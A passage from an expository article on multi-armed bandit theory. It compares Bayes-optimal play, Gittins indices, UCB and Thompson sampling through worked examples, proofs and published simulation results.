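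There is no separate bonus for exploring. What a pull teaches the player enters through V_{n−1}, because better information leads to better choices later.

### No reason to randomise

Suppose the player pulls each arm k with probability q_k and plays optimally afterwards. The expected total is then a weighted average of the Q-values, which cannot be larger than the largest of them:

$$\sum_k q_k\,Q_n(x,k)\;\le\;\max_k Q_n(x,k)$$

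The expected total reward is linear in the pull probabilities, so the player can always do at least as well by putting all the probability on one arm. Randomising does equally well only when the arms that share the probability are tied. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, accordingly writes the optimal policy as a deterministic function of the posterior.

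For any prior and any horizon, some deterministic policy has an expected total reward under the prior at least as high as Thompson sampling's. Thompson sampling gives some probability to every arm that might be the best, so it loses expected reward whenever one of those arms has a lower Q-value than another. The randomness therefore has to be justified in some other way, such as by the computation needed to find the optimal policy or by a different objective. Later researchers did construct objectives under which a random choice is optimal.

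Trial designers often want random allocation for statistical reasons. Jacko describes a 2007 proposal by Cheng and Berry that makes it a constraint. For example, the designer might allow only two actions, a 90% chance of one treatment or a 90% chance of the other, and dynamic programming then picks between them for each patient. Moving the two percentages towards 50 gradually turns the optimal design into an equal split.

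### Two pulls, worked through

Take a new arm with a uniform prior and a known arm that pays p on average, and let the player have two pulls. If the player starts with the new arm, it succeeds with probability 1/2. Its posterior mean then moves to 2/3 after a success or 1/3 after a failure, and the player uses whichever arm looks better for the last pull. The two Q-values are

$$Q_2(\text{new})=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\max\!\big(\tfrac23,p\big)+\tfrac12\max\!\big(\tfrac13,p\big)$$

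$$Q_2(\text{known})=p+\max\!\big(\tfrac12,p\big)$$

For p between 1/2 and 2/3 these come to 5/6 + p/2 and 2p, which are equal at p = 5/9. Checking the other ranges of p confirms that the optimal player tries the new arm first exactly when p is below 5/9. When p is between 1/2 and 5/9, the player passes up an arm with a higher expected reward to gain information.

A player who follows Thompson sampling tries the new arm first with probability 1 − p. Suppose p = 0.6. The optimal player pulls the known arm twice and expects 1.2. Under Thompson sampling, the player starts with the new arm with probability 0.4. That pull is worth 0.5, and the second pull turns out to be worth 0.6 on average, for a total of 1.1. Otherwise the player starts with the known arm, earns 0.6 and faces the same lottery again, which is worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56. The overall expectation is

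$$0.4\times1.1+0.6\times1.16=1.136$$

More than half of the missing 0.064 comes from the last pull, when the player has no later round in which to use what they learn.

| Known arm pays | Optimum | Greedy policy | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.033 | 1.033 | 0.944 |
| 0.52 | 1.093 | 1.040 | 1.041 |
| 0.60 | 1.200 | 1.200 | 1.136 |

The greedy policy is optimal in two of these rows, and Thompson sampling does much worse in both. In the middle row, where exploring helps, the two policies fall short of the optimum by about the same amount. A horizon of two pulls is the least favourable setting for a rule that explores.

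The optimal first choice depends on the number of pulls left. The highest p at which the new arm is still worth trying first is 1/2 with one pull left, 5/9 with two, 13/22 (about 0.59) with three and about 0.62 with four, and it approaches 1 as the horizon grows. So if the known arm has p = 0.6, the optimal player ignores the new arm when there are three pulls or fewer and starts with it when there are four or more. Thompson sampling starts with the new arm with probability 0.4 in every case.

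Optimal play also stays with a winning arm, which Thompson sampling does not always do. In *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit* (1972), Berry proved that for two independent Bernoulli arms, if the optimal arm succeeds, it remains optimal for the next pull. This justifies the half of Robbins's switching rule about staying after a head. Under Thompson sampling with two untried arms, the player still has a one-in-three chance of switching after a success on the first pull.

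### An index for each arm

The thresholds 1/2, 5/9, 13/22 and so on already amount to an index. Bradt, Johnson and Karlin showed that when one arm is known, the optimal player pulls the unknown arm as long as a certain number is above the known arm's payoff, then switches to the known arm for good. That number depends only on the unknown arm's posterior and how many rounds remain. The player never switches back because pulling the known arm changes no belief and leaves fewer rounds in which new information could help.

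An index had appeared earlier in a different setting. One of Bellman's examples in 1954 has two gold mines and a fragile machine. Each dig either extracts a fixed fraction of a mine's gold or breaks the machine permanently. The best plan is to calculate, for each mine separately, the expected gold from the next dig divided by the chance of breaking the machine, and to dig where this ratio is higher. Bellman warned that such simple rules fail in more complicated problems.

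With several unknown arms, the value of trying one depends on what the others offer as a fallback, so it was not obvious that each arm could be valued separately. Gittins and Jones (1974) and Gittins (1979) showed that this is possible when play continues forever and future rewards are discounted geometrically, so that a reward s rounds from now is multiplied by γ^s for a fixed γ between 0 and 1. Equivalently, the game ends after each pull with probability 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.75 the player expects four pulls in all.

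The definition uses a stopping time, which is a rule for when to stop pulling that depends only on the rewards seen so far. The Gittins index of an arm is the best achievable ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time:

$$G=\sup_{\tau\ge1}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{s=1}^{\tau}\gamma^{\,s-1}X_s\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{s=1}^{\tau}\gamma^{\,s-1}\big]}$$

X_s is the reward from the arm's s-th pull from now, and the maximum runs over all stopping times τ that make at least one pull. For an arm with a uniform prior and γ = 0.75, pulling once and stopping gives a ratio of 0.5. Pulling until the first failure gives about 0.612, because the player stays longer with the arm when it is good. The best stopping rule is a little more tolerant and gives 0.6211. That figure comes from the table Gittins published in 1979, part of which appears in *Gittens Index* (2019), a reference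 page on the website Statistics.com. (The page labels the entry as one win and one loss, but the value belongs to the belief Beta(1, 1), which is the uniform prior.)

G is also the value of λ at which the player is indifferent between the unknown arm and a known arm that always gives reward λ. If the known arm is the only alternative, the player should try the unknown arm when λ is below G and leave it alone when λ is above G. Kaufmann describes G as the highest fee per pull at which playing is worthwhile if the player may stop at any time. In our example, the index exceeds the arm's expected reward by 0.12, which is how much the player should be willing to give up per pull, at this discount rate, for the chance to discover that the arm is good.

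Gittins proved that the player maximises expected discounted reward by computing this index for every arm and pulling the arm with the highest one. This splits a problem whose state has two numbers for every arm into separate one-arm problems, each with a state of two numbers.

### Why it works

Richard Weber gave a short proof in 1992 that builds on the fee. In it, a casino charges for each pull and sets the initial fee for every arm equal to its index. At that price the player can at best break even. If an arm does badly and its index falls below the fee, the casino lowers the fee to the new index, so that continuing is a fair bet again. The casino never raises a fee, so each arm's fees form a nonincreasing sequence, which depends on that arm's own rewards and not on when the player pulls it.

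Under any policy, a player's expected discounted reward is at most the expected discounted fees they pay. The player pays the most in discounted fees by always pulling the arm with the highest current fee, since this puts the large fees early, when they are discounted least. A player who follows the Gittins index does this, and also breaks even because they leave an arm only when its index has dropped to its fee. Their expected discounted reward therefore equals the most a player could pay in fees under any policy, so no policy has a higher expected reward.

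The proof requires the arms to be independent, because otherwise a pull of one arm would change the fees on another. It also requires that the fair fee not depend on the date. Under geometric discounting, the next round always counts for γ times as much as the current one, so an arm that nobody pulls keeps its index. Under any other discounting, the relative weights of present and future rounds change over time. With a fixed horizon, for example, all rounds count fully until the last one and nothing counts after it, so an arm that nobody pulls loses value simply because fewer rounds remain. Jacko notes that one can treat the remaining time as part of each arm's state, but then every arm changes in every round, which the theorem does not cover.

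With a fixed horizon, there may be no correct index, as a small example shows. A player has two undiscounted pulls. An all-or-nothing arm has a success rate of either 0 or 1, with equal probability. A steadier arm has a success rate of 1/2 with probability 5/7, and 1 with probability 2/7. If these are the only arms, the optimal player starts with the all-or-nothing arm, for an expected total of 1.321 against 1.286 for starting with the steadier one. Adding a third arm with a known expected reward of 0.65 makes it best to start with the steadier arm. The expected totals are then 1.339 for starting with the steadier arm, 1.325 for the all-or-nothing arm and 1.3 for the known arm. The known arm raises the expected reward of the second pull from 0.5 to 0.65 if the steadier arm fails, but only from 0.643 to 0.65 if the all-or-nothing arm fails. An index policy scores each arm separately, so adding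 a third arm cannot change how it ranks the other two.

People still use a finite-horizon version of the index, computed as if each arm faced only a known alternative. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) gives an example with two pulls and Gaussian rewards of variance 1 in which this index policy is suboptimal. The player's beliefs about the two arms' mean rewards are N(0, 1) and N(ν, 1/2). The indices are 0.195 and ν + 0.113, so the index policy starts with the less uncertain arm when ν is above 0.0825. The optimal policy does so only when ν is above 0.1165.

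At ν = 0.1 the index policy therefore makes the wrong choice, and its expected reward is 0.318, compared with 0.335 for the optimal policy. Each index values information as if the fallback were worth exactly the index, but the real fallbacks here are worth 0.1 and 0. The loss is small, and in Kaufmann's simulations of two Bernoulli arms over up to 70 pulls, the finite-horizon index policy had almost the same Bayesian regret as the optimal policy.

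### Incomplete learning

The optimal policy for discounted rewards can settle permanently on the wrong arm. Suppose again that the player has a known arm that pays 0.4 and a new arm with a uniform prior, and that γ is 0.75. After one failure, the new arm's index is 0.4256, so the player tries it again, which the greedy player would not do. After a second failure, the index falls to 0.3182, and the player switches to the known arm permanently. If the new arm's true rate is 0.6, the first two tries both fail with probability 0.16. The posterior probability that the new arm is better is still 0.22 at that point, but another try would lower the expected immediate reward, and the discounted future gain is too small to make up for it.

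In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild published a paper on market pricing as a bandit problem. A shopkeeper does not know what customers will pay, and each possible price is an arm. Rothschild showed that a shopkeeper who experiments optimally has a positive probability of settling permanently on the wrong price. Two shops with identical customers could therefore charge different prices indefinitely, even if both owners behaved rationally.

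Monica Brezzi and Tze Leung Lai showed in 2000 that with several arms and geometric discounting, the optimal player eventually pulls only one arm, and that arm has a positive probability of not being the best. This happens because an arm's index does not change while the arm is not being pulled, the same property that makes Gittins's theorem work. If the current arm's index never again drops below another arm's, the player never returns to that other arm.

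Incomplete learning is therefore not a flaw by the player's own standard. At γ = 0.75, all the rounds after the twentieth carry 0.3% of the total weight, so a permanent mistake reduces the discounted reward only slightly. But a player who cares about the distant future would find it hard to accept a policy that may be permanently wrong. Thompson sampling would keep returning to the new arm.

In 1981, Frank Kelly studied the limit as γ approaches 1 for Bernoulli arms that share the same prior. He found that the optimal policy approaches a simple rule, which is to pull the arm with the fewest failures and break ties in favour of the one with the most successes. Jacko calls this infinite-horizon result the only known optimal solution in analytical form. Learning is complete under Kelly's rule because an arm with a success rate below 1 keeps failing, which sends the player back to the others.

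However, the rule makes poor use of what the player learns. Because it keeps the failure counts about level, it pulls each arm in proportion to one divided by that arm's failure rate. With success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the worse arm gets 2 pulls for every 2.5 of the better one, or 44% of the total, and regret grows linearly. A player with unlimited patience always prefers to explore a little longer before settling on the arm that looks best. Neither a fixed discount factor nor the limit of perfect patience gives a policy with low regret for every set of means.

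### How far exact computation reaches

For a finite horizon, the Bellman equation still defines the optimum, and the remaining obstacle is the number of states. With two Bernoulli arms, a state consists of four numbers, the successes and failures on each arm. A hundred pulls involve about 4.4 million states, and a thousand pulls about 42 billion. For a hundred pulls, a third arm raises the count to 1.6 billion, and ten arms raise it above 10²².

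In 1964, Steck ran the recursion on a Univac computer for 25 pulls. Jacko reports that much bigger problems are now feasible than the field commonly believes. His software solves the two-armed problem for 300 pulls in under three seconds. On a computer with about 32 gigabytes of memory, it can handle 4,440 pulls if the user wants only the best next action, or 1,440 if the user wants to store the best action for every possible state. The usual home-made programs he compared it with were about a hundred times slower and ran out of memory at 240 to 420 pulls. So the designer of a clinical trial with two treatments and a few hundred patients can compute the Bayes-optimal allocation. Ease of computation is therefore not a reason to choose Thompson sampling for such a trial, though it is a strong one with ten arms.

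Index policies scale much better, because each arm needs only its own table. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, argues that Gittins indices no longer deserve their reputation for being hard to compute when rewards are Bernoulli or Gaussian, and supplies free software. The finite-horizon version takes more work, because the index also depends on the time left. Kaufmann computed it for Bernoulli arms up to a horizon of 1,000, and Lattimore for Gaussian arms up to about 10,000.

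### The Lai–Robbins bound

In 1985 Lai and Robbins returned to Robbins's original question, in which there is no prior and the player wants low regret whatever the means are. They proved a limit on how well anyone can do. Kaufmann and Garivier state the theorem for policies whose regret, at every set of means, grows more slowly than any positive power of T. This excludes the greedy policy and the discounted Gittins policy, both of which have linear regret at some means. For any policy that qualifies, the number of pulls of each inferior arm a satisfies

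$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon_T)\,\frac{\ln T}{d(\mu_a,\mu^*)}$$

Here ε_T is a quantity that shrinks to zero as T grows, μ_a is the mean of that arm, μ* is the highest mean, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how quickly data from one distribution rule out another. For Bernoulli arms it is

$$d(x,y)=x\ln\frac{x}{y}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}$$

With success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, d(0.5, 0.6) is 0.0204. Its inverse is 49, so in the long run the player has to pull the worse arm at least about 49 ln T times. That is 451 pulls and a regret of 45 for T = 10,000, and 677 pulls and a regret of 68 for T = 1,000,000. The bound applies only to long horizons. At T = 100 the formula gives 226 pulls, which is more than the player has.

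The proof compares the real problem with an imaginary one that differs only in that the worse arm has a mean reward slightly above 0.6. A good policy must neglect this arm in the real problem and favour it in the imaginary one, but the player can tell the two problems apart only by pulling it. If a policy neglected the arm in the imaginary problem with a probability much above 1/T, its regret there would be too high. So the results that lead the player to neglect the arm must be roughly T times as likely in the real problem as in the imaginary one. Each pull of the arm adds 0.0204 on average to the logarithm of that likelihood ratio, so reaching ln T takes 49 ln T pulls.

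Lai later showed that the corresponding rate for Bayesian regret is of order (ln T)². It is larger because the prior includes pairs of arms that are almost equal and take very long to tell apart. For two Bernoulli arms with uniform priors, the version of the bound that Kaufmann proves is (ln T)²/6, or about 14 at T = 10,000. Not even the Bayes-optimal policy can beat this rate in the long run. Lai also showed that some simple index policies reach it, at least when the possible parameters lie within a bounded range. Over long horizons, planning through every future belief therefore improves only the smaller terms. This makes it less surprising that a rule without planning could also do well.

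### Upper confidence bounds

The best-known index policy outside the Bayesian tradition dates from 2002, when Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published a policy they called UCB1. Lai and Robbins had already used indices of a similar type, but UCB1 was very simple and came with a regret guarantee for every T. The player pulls each arm once, and afterwards in round t pulls the arm with the highest value of

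$$\hat\mu_k+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_k}}$$

where μ̂_k is the arm's average reward so far and n_k is its number of pulls. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard inequality limits the probability that the average of n rewards is more than c below the true mean to exp(−2nc²). Putting the square root in place of c gives t⁻⁴. The index is therefore the top of a confidence interval that almost certainly contains the true mean, and the player acts as if every arm were as good as the data plausibly allow.

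Suppose after 100 rounds one arm has averaged 0.6 over 80 pulls and another 0.5 over 20. Their indices are 0.6 + 0.34 = 0.94 and 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the player pulls the second arm. With uniform priors, Thompson sampling would pull it with a probability of only about 20%.

The ln t in the formula prevents incomplete learning. While the player neglects an arm, its n_k stays fixed and ln t keeps growing, so its index rises until the player has to pull the arm again, whereas its Gittins index would not change.

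An inferior arm is very unlikely to attract more pulls once twice its bonus is smaller than its shortfall Δ, which happens after about 8 ln T/Δ² pulls. For means of 0.5 and 0.6 that comes to 800 ln T, far above the 49 ln T that Lai and Robbins showed to be unavoidable. The inequality itself accounts for little of this gap, since its exponent for a shortfall of 0.1 is 2Δ² = 0.02, almost the same as the divergence of 0.0204. One factor of four comes from the size of the bonus, which holds the failure probability to t⁻⁴ when about 1/t would be enough. Another comes from requiring twice the bonus, rather than the bonus alone, to fall below the shortfall, which allows for an average that is a full bonus too high. Kaufmann and Garivier describe a refinement, KL-UCB, that builds the confidence interval from the divergence d with a failure probability of roughly 1/t and matches the Lai–Robbins bound.

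For Gaussian arms, the Gittins index is close to an upper confidence bound when the discount factor γ is near 1. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proves that the index equals the γ-quantile of the posterior plus an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. The γ-quantile is the value that the arm's mean falls below with posterior probability γ. For γ = 0.99, it lies 2.33 posterior standard deviations above the posterior mean.

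Lattimore's bounds for the finite-horizon index have the same form. The index is at most about 2.8 posterior standard deviations above the mean with 1,000 rounds left, and at most about 1.5 with ten, so the bonus shrinks towards the end. UCB1 and Thompson sampling do not make this adjustment because they do not use the horizon. Lattimore also proves that the finite-horizon index policy, although designed for average performance over a prior, has regret of order ln T at every fixed set of Gaussian means when started from a flat prior.

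Kaufmann analyses Bayes-UCB, which uses a posterior quantile as the index, at a level that rises towards 1 over the rounds. She proves that a slight variant reaches the Lai–Robbins bound for Bernoulli, Gaussian and similar rewards. Thompson sampling also uses a posterior quantile as the index, because a draw from an arm's posterior is a quantile at a level chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the arms are independent, the player draws a new level for each arm in each round. A UCB player therefore uses an optimistic estimate for every arm in every round, while a player who follows Thompson sampling does so only for some arms in some rounds.

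The table compares the three approaches by what the player computes, what the method assumes and what it is meant to achieve.

| Policy | What the player computes | What it assumes | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gittins index | For each arm, the best ratio of discounted reward to discounted time over all stopping times | A prior, independent arms, endless play and geometric discounting | Expected discounted reward, exactly |
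| UCB1 | For each arm, the average reward plus √(2 ln t/n) | Rewards between 0 and 1; no prior | Nothing exactly; the bonus is set to keep regret of order ln T at every set of means |
| Thompson sampling | One draw of all the means from the posterior | A prior and a model of the rewards; the arms may be related | Thompson stated no objective for total reward |

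## From 2010: Experiments against index policies

Thompson sampling came back into use because it did well in experiments. Russo and colleagues credit the revival partly to two influential articles, one by a statistician at Google in 2010 and one by two researchers at Yahoo in 2011. Almost no theory existed at the time to explain the results.

### Testing web pages

Scott (2010) wrote *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit* with a focus on companies that test several versions of a web page on real visitors. Each version is an arm, and the reward is 1 if the visitor converts, meaning they buy something or sign up. Scott conceded that Thompson sampling was "not known to optimize any specific utility function", but recommended it because it needs no tuning and works with any model whose posterior one can sample.

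He simulated 100 experiments with ten arms each, drawing the conversion rates uniformly between 0 and 0.1. One arm stood for the existing page, whose rate the player already knew from a million earlier visits. Results arrived in batches of about 1,000 visitors, and the player updated the posterior only between batches. An experiment ended when one arm had a posterior probability above 0.95 of being the best, or after 100 batches. Splitting visitors equally lost more than ten times as many conversions as Thompson sampling, up to about 6,000 per experiment against about 350.

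The greedy policy did badly for a different reason. The player's prior was uniform between 0 and 1, so an untried arm had an estimated mean of 0.5, far above the estimate for any arm already tried. The greedy player therefore gave each arm a whole batch in turn. The average arm's conversion rate is about 0.041 below that of the best of the ten, so these opening batches lost about 400 conversions, more than Thompson sampling typically lost in an entire experiment.

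With the first ten batches left out, Thompson sampling still had the lowest average regret and a much smaller spread. Greedy policies more often had zero regret, but they had more regret when they chose the wrong arm. Thompson sampling's lead over one greedy policy, which always pulls the arm most likely to be best, was not statistically significant.

Scott then let the player update after every pull, for 10,000 pulls, and added the Gittins index with discount factors of 0.999 and 0.8. Thompson sampling earned the least of the four policies, and the Gittins index with a factor of 0.999 earned the most. But Thompson sampling's regret varied least between runs, and it ended on the best arm most often.

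Finding the best arm and earning the most are different goals here. With ten rates drawn between 0 and 0.1, the best two differ by about 0.009 on average. For such a pair, the Lai–Robbins formula gives about 1,900 ln T pulls of the second-best arm, or nearly 18,000 at T = 10,000, more than the whole experiment. A player therefore loses little by ending the comparison early, and continuing it sacrifices reward for information that arrives too late to use.

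Scott's last simulation ran Thompson sampling with two different models on 120 pages, built from four features with two, three, four and five options. One model treated the pages as 120 unrelated arms. The other assumed that each feature contributes separately to the conversion rate, which leaves only 11 numbers to learn. Over 10,000 visitors, Thompson sampling lost an average of 745 conversions with the first model and 166 with the second. The Gittins index cannot exploit this kind of structure because its theory requires independent arms.

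### Simulations against UCB

In 2011, Chapelle and Li compared Thompson sampling with UCB in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, using problems with 10 or 100 arms. The best arm had an expected reward of 0.5, and the others all had 0.4 or all had 0.48. Runs lasted from one million to 100 million pulls, and they averaged the results over 100 runs. Thompson sampling had lower regret than UCB in all four combinations of arm count and expected reward.

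Thompson sampling's regret also grew at close to the slowest rate that the Lai–Robbins bound allows, which is about 225 ln T for ten arms when one has a reward probability of 0.5 and the rest 0.48. The bound doesn't limit early regret, so only the growth rates are comparable, and Chapelle and Li shifted the bound's line to start at the corner of each plot.

Two further simulations altered the rule. One of them never let a draw fall below the arm's posterior mean. Other researchers had suggested this change because lowering the estimate of an uncertain arm seems to serve no purpose. It reduced regret only slightly. Chapelle and Li's explanation is that with many arms, the winning arm's draw is usually above its mean already.

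The other change altered the width of the posterior. Dividing both parameters of the beta distribution by a number α leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the variance by about α. The paper mistakenly gives the factor as α². Values of α below 1 reduce exploration. They often lowered the average regret, but some runs then had very high regret, and on long horizons the average was worse than with the true posterior. So the exact posterior is not necessarily the best distribution to draw from over a moderate horizon.

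### Delayed results

Websites often process clicks in batches, so a player must make many choices before seeing any results. Chapelle and Li simulated this with a pool of ten items. At each step, there was a 1/1,000 chance that a new item replaced one of the ten. The items' success rates came from a Beta(4, 4) distribution, which is centred on 0.5. The table shows the regret after a million steps, averaged over 100 runs.

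| Steps between updates | UCB | Thompson sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 25,662 | 9,049 | 2.84 |
| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 | 3.22 |
| 316 | 77,687 | 21,594 | 3.60 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 | 3.82 |

The player learns nothing between two updates, so a UCB player computes practically the same indices each time and pulls the same arm until the next results arrive. If that arm is poor, the player repeats the loss up to a thousand times and learns far more about the arm than they need. A player using Thompson sampling also has a fixed posterior during the batch, but draws a new sample from it for every pull. This spreads the batch over the arms in proportion to their probabilities of being best, which limits the loss on any poor arm and gives results for several arms.

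New items make the difference larger. Suppose the best known item has a success rate of 0.7 when a new one appears. The new item has the highest UCB index, so UCB gives it the whole next batch of 1,000 pulls. Under Thompson sampling with a uniform prior, the draw for the new item exceeds 0.7 with probability 0.3, so it gets about 300 of those pulls. New items succeed half the time on average, so UCB gets about 200 fewer successes in that batch than it would by staying on the known item, and Thompson sampling gets about 60 fewer.

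With 1,000 steps between updates, about one new item arrives per batch. UCB then loses 0.226 per step, compared with about 0.25 for picking items at random, so it hardly benefits from learning.

Delay also increased Thompson sampling's regret, which was 6.5 times higher with a delay of 1,000 steps than with a delay of one. The random draws can explain why the ratio of UCB's regret to Thompson sampling's rose with delay, but not why it was already 2.65 when results came at once. A UCB player could count pulls whose results are still pending, which would lower an arm's index during the batch, but Chapelle and Li do not report trying this.

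### Advertisements and news articles

For a test closer to real use, Chapelle and Li took visits and advertisements from Yahoo's records. On average, 1,364 of the 66,373 advertisements were eligible for a given visit. Nobody knows whether a visitor would have clicked on an advertisement that the site did not show, so they simulated the clicks with a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The player fitted its own logistic regression, updated it every hour and used a separate Gaussian distribution to represent the uncertainty about each weight. For each visit, Thompson sampling drew one set of weights from these distributions and showed the advertisement with the highest predicted click probability.

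Over four days, Thompson sampling's regret in click-through rate was 3.81%, or 3.72% when the player halved the posterior standard deviations before drawing. The best result for LinUCB, a version of UCB for linear models, was 4.14%. The greedy policy had 5.00% and random choice 31.95%. LinUCB kept improving up to the largest exploration setting that Chapelle and Li tried, so its best setting may be higher still.

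The greedy policy did well because the advertisement that looks best varies from visit to visit, so always choosing it still produces some exploration. Adding random choices (ε-greedy) made almost no difference, since a random advertisement is usually a bad one. The test also favours any policy that uses the posterior, because the clicks came from the kind of formula that the player was fitting, so it cannot show what happens when the model is wrong.

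The news test used real clicks. For seven days in June 2009, Yahoo showed a random fraction of its front-page visitors an article picked at random from a pool of about 20, and recorded over 34 million events. To evaluate a policy, one goes through the events in order and keeps those where the policy would have picked the article the visitor saw. This gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's click-through rate but discards about 19 events in 20.

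The policies received results after a delay of 10, 30 or 60 minutes. UCB did well with the shortest delay but fell behind as the delay grew. With the 60-minute delay, Thompson sampling had a significantly higher click-through rate than the other policies. These data from real readers support the findings of the delay simulation.

### Closer to the optimum

Policies that plan for the horizon are harder to beat than UCB. Kaufmann compared Thompson sampling and KL-UCB with four Bayesian-inspired index policies, including the finite-horizon Gittins index. She simulated two Bernoulli arms for 1,000 pulls, first with means of 0.05 and 0.15, then with 0.75 and 0.8, and averaged over 10,000 runs. The four policies did about as well as Thompson sampling or better. With means of 0.05 and 0.15, the finite-horizon Gittins index had clearly lower regret than all the other policies.

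One of the four was Bayes-UCB, which ranks arms by a high posterior quantile. Kaufmann found that it performed about as well as Thompson sampling, with small differences in either direction. Since Bayes-UCB is deterministic, random draws cannot be essential to low regret when results arrive immediately. Both policies use the posterior to measure uncertainty.

She also estimated Bayesian regret under uniform priors, with 5 to 20 arms, 20,000 pulls and 50,000 runs. Thompson sampling's regret grew in proportion to (ln T)², the slowest growth possible, and at about the rate she gives for the lower bound. She conjectured that the rule is optimal in this long-run sense. However, her rate for K arms, (K − 1)/(K + 1), is twice what her own theorem yields. For two arms, it would be 1/3 instead of the 1/6 in the previous section. If the simulated regret did follow her rate, it grew about twice as fast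 as the true lower bound, so the runs support the conjecture less than they seem to.

Short horizons are harder for Thompson sampling. In *Parameterized Exploration*, Clifton, Wu and Laber (2019) ran 192 simulations of 50 pulls each with Bernoulli arms, testing standard policies and versions tuned to the horizon. In tuned Thompson sampling, the player moves each draw towards the posterior mean, and moves it further as the end approaches. The player chooses the schedule with the lowest expected regret under current beliefs. The table shows average regret, with standard errors between 0.13 and 0.32.

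| Policy | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-horizon Gittins index | 1.50 | 2.72 | 4.37 |
| Thompson sampling | 2.39 | 3.41 | 6.45 |
| Thompson sampling, tuned | 1.02 | 2.88 | 4.33 |
| UCB with a fixed 95% bound | 1.89 | 3.28 | 5.92 |
| UCB, tuned | 1.08 | 3.11 | 4.21 |
| ε-greedy with ε = 0.05 | 2.78 | 2.67 | 4.58 |

Plain Thompson sampling had between 1.25 and 1.6 times the regret of the Gittins index. With ten arms it did worse than ε-greedy, which is usually the weakest of the standard methods. Fifty pulls allow an average of only five per arm, and Thompson sampling keeps exploring even when too few pulls remain to use the results. Tuning it to the horizon removed the gap. In two-armed problems the tuned version had lower regret than the Gittins index, but the difference was less than two standard errors.

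Clifton and colleagues found the same weakness with Gaussian arms, for which they did not compute the Gittins index. With five or ten arms, untuned Thompson sampling had the highest regret of the ten versions they tried, whether the noise was high or low.

### What beating UCB proves

Jacko measured how far UCB is from optimal. Instead of simulating, he worked backwards from the last round for two Bernoulli arms, which gives the expected regret without sampling error. The arms differed by 0.2, with the better one paying 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the horizon ran from 120 to 2,400 pulls. His UCB index is the average reward plus

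$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\,\ln(t+1)}{n_k}}$$

where α = 2 gives essentially UCB1, and many researchers use α = 1. Both had five to ten times the regret of the Bayes-optimal policy. The best value he found was α = 0.18, far below what the theory of UCB covers, and it still gave about twice the optimal regret.

Very simple policies also did better than standard UCB. One pulls the arm with the fewest failures for the first 2√T pulls (60 when T = 900) and then follows the greedy policy. It had about the same regret as the tuned UCB. That was about a third of standard UCB's regret, but still well above the optimum.

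In their 2011 experiments, Chapelle and Li used a tighter confidence bound than UCB1's and found that UCB1 had higher regret. But for an arm that succeeds half the time, the main part of their bonus corresponds to α = 0.5 in Jacko's formula, and they added a further term. Some of the advantage of Thompson sampling over UCB in their results may therefore come from the UCB policy exploring too much.

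Jacko scored only deterministic policies and the equal split, so his calculations do not show how close Thompson sampling, a randomised method, comes to the optimum. The evidence on that question comes from simulations like those of Kaufmann and of Clifton and colleagues, each run for particular means and horizons.

### Uses outside the simulator

Scott (2014), in *Multi-armed bandit experiments in the online service economy*, gives an economic reason for Thompson sampling's popularity with internet companies. In agriculture and manufacturing, much of an experiment's cost comes from obtaining the experimental units. A website already has its visitors, so the main cost is regret, the business it loses by showing some of them a worse version.

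Engineers at Microsoft evaluated Thompson sampling policies offline for a system that suggests search queries. With the right implementation, the click-through rate rose while the system collected exploratory data to train its next ranking model, although companies usually assume that exploring reduces clicks.

*BALLAD* (Verma, Anand and Ranu, 2026) tests Thompson sampling on choosing which language model should improve a program. At each step, the system picks one of four models, shows it some of the earlier programs and asks for a better one. The programs solve hard planning problems, such as finding short delivery routes, and the reward is the new program's score. Averaged over three problems, the final error measure (lower is better) was 6.517 for Thompson sampling, 6.378 for picking a model at random, 6.243 for UCB and 6.134 for the paper's own method.

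Thompson sampling was unlikely to do well in this setting. The goal is one excellent program, so a model that usually fails but occasionally produces something outstanding is more useful than its average reward indicates. The rewards also change over time, because good programs become harder to improve, and one model's output becomes another's starting point. The version of Thompson sampling for fixed, separate arms accounts for none of this. Verma and colleagues ran each policy only three times, and the standard deviations for UCB and random choice were about 0.36, larger than the gaps between them. Most of the shortfall came from one problem, packing items into bins.

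*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) reports a test in which the player sends each question to one of several language models, a setup closer to the usual bandit problem. A linear version of Thompson sampling scored slightly higher than LinUCB in all three settings: 0.466 against 0.452, 0.272 against 0.251, and 0.191 against 0.190. But in the second setting, random choice beat both with a score of 0.293.

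### Reading the simulations

Simulations are useful because the researcher knows the true means and can measure regret, which nobody can do on a live website. One clear failure is also enough to refute a general claim. Jacko notes that his four pairs of arms are enough to rule out many policies, but do not guarantee that the policies that do well on them will do well elsewhere.

Simulations provide less evidence about causes. Thompson sampling and UCB differ in several ways at once, including the random draws, the prior and the amount of exploration, so comparing their total regret cannot separate the effects of these differences. An experiment that changes a single feature can isolate its effect. For example, varying only the feedback delay revealed the benefit of random draws.

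Averages can also hide rare runs with very high regret. In the earlier example, where the arms have mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, the greedy policy settles on the worse arm with probability at least 0.01. Scott used 100 runs for most comparisons, as did Chapelle and Li. If that probability were exactly 0.01, a set of 100 runs would contain no such case 37% of the time, and the greedy policy would look excellent even though its expected regret grows linearly.

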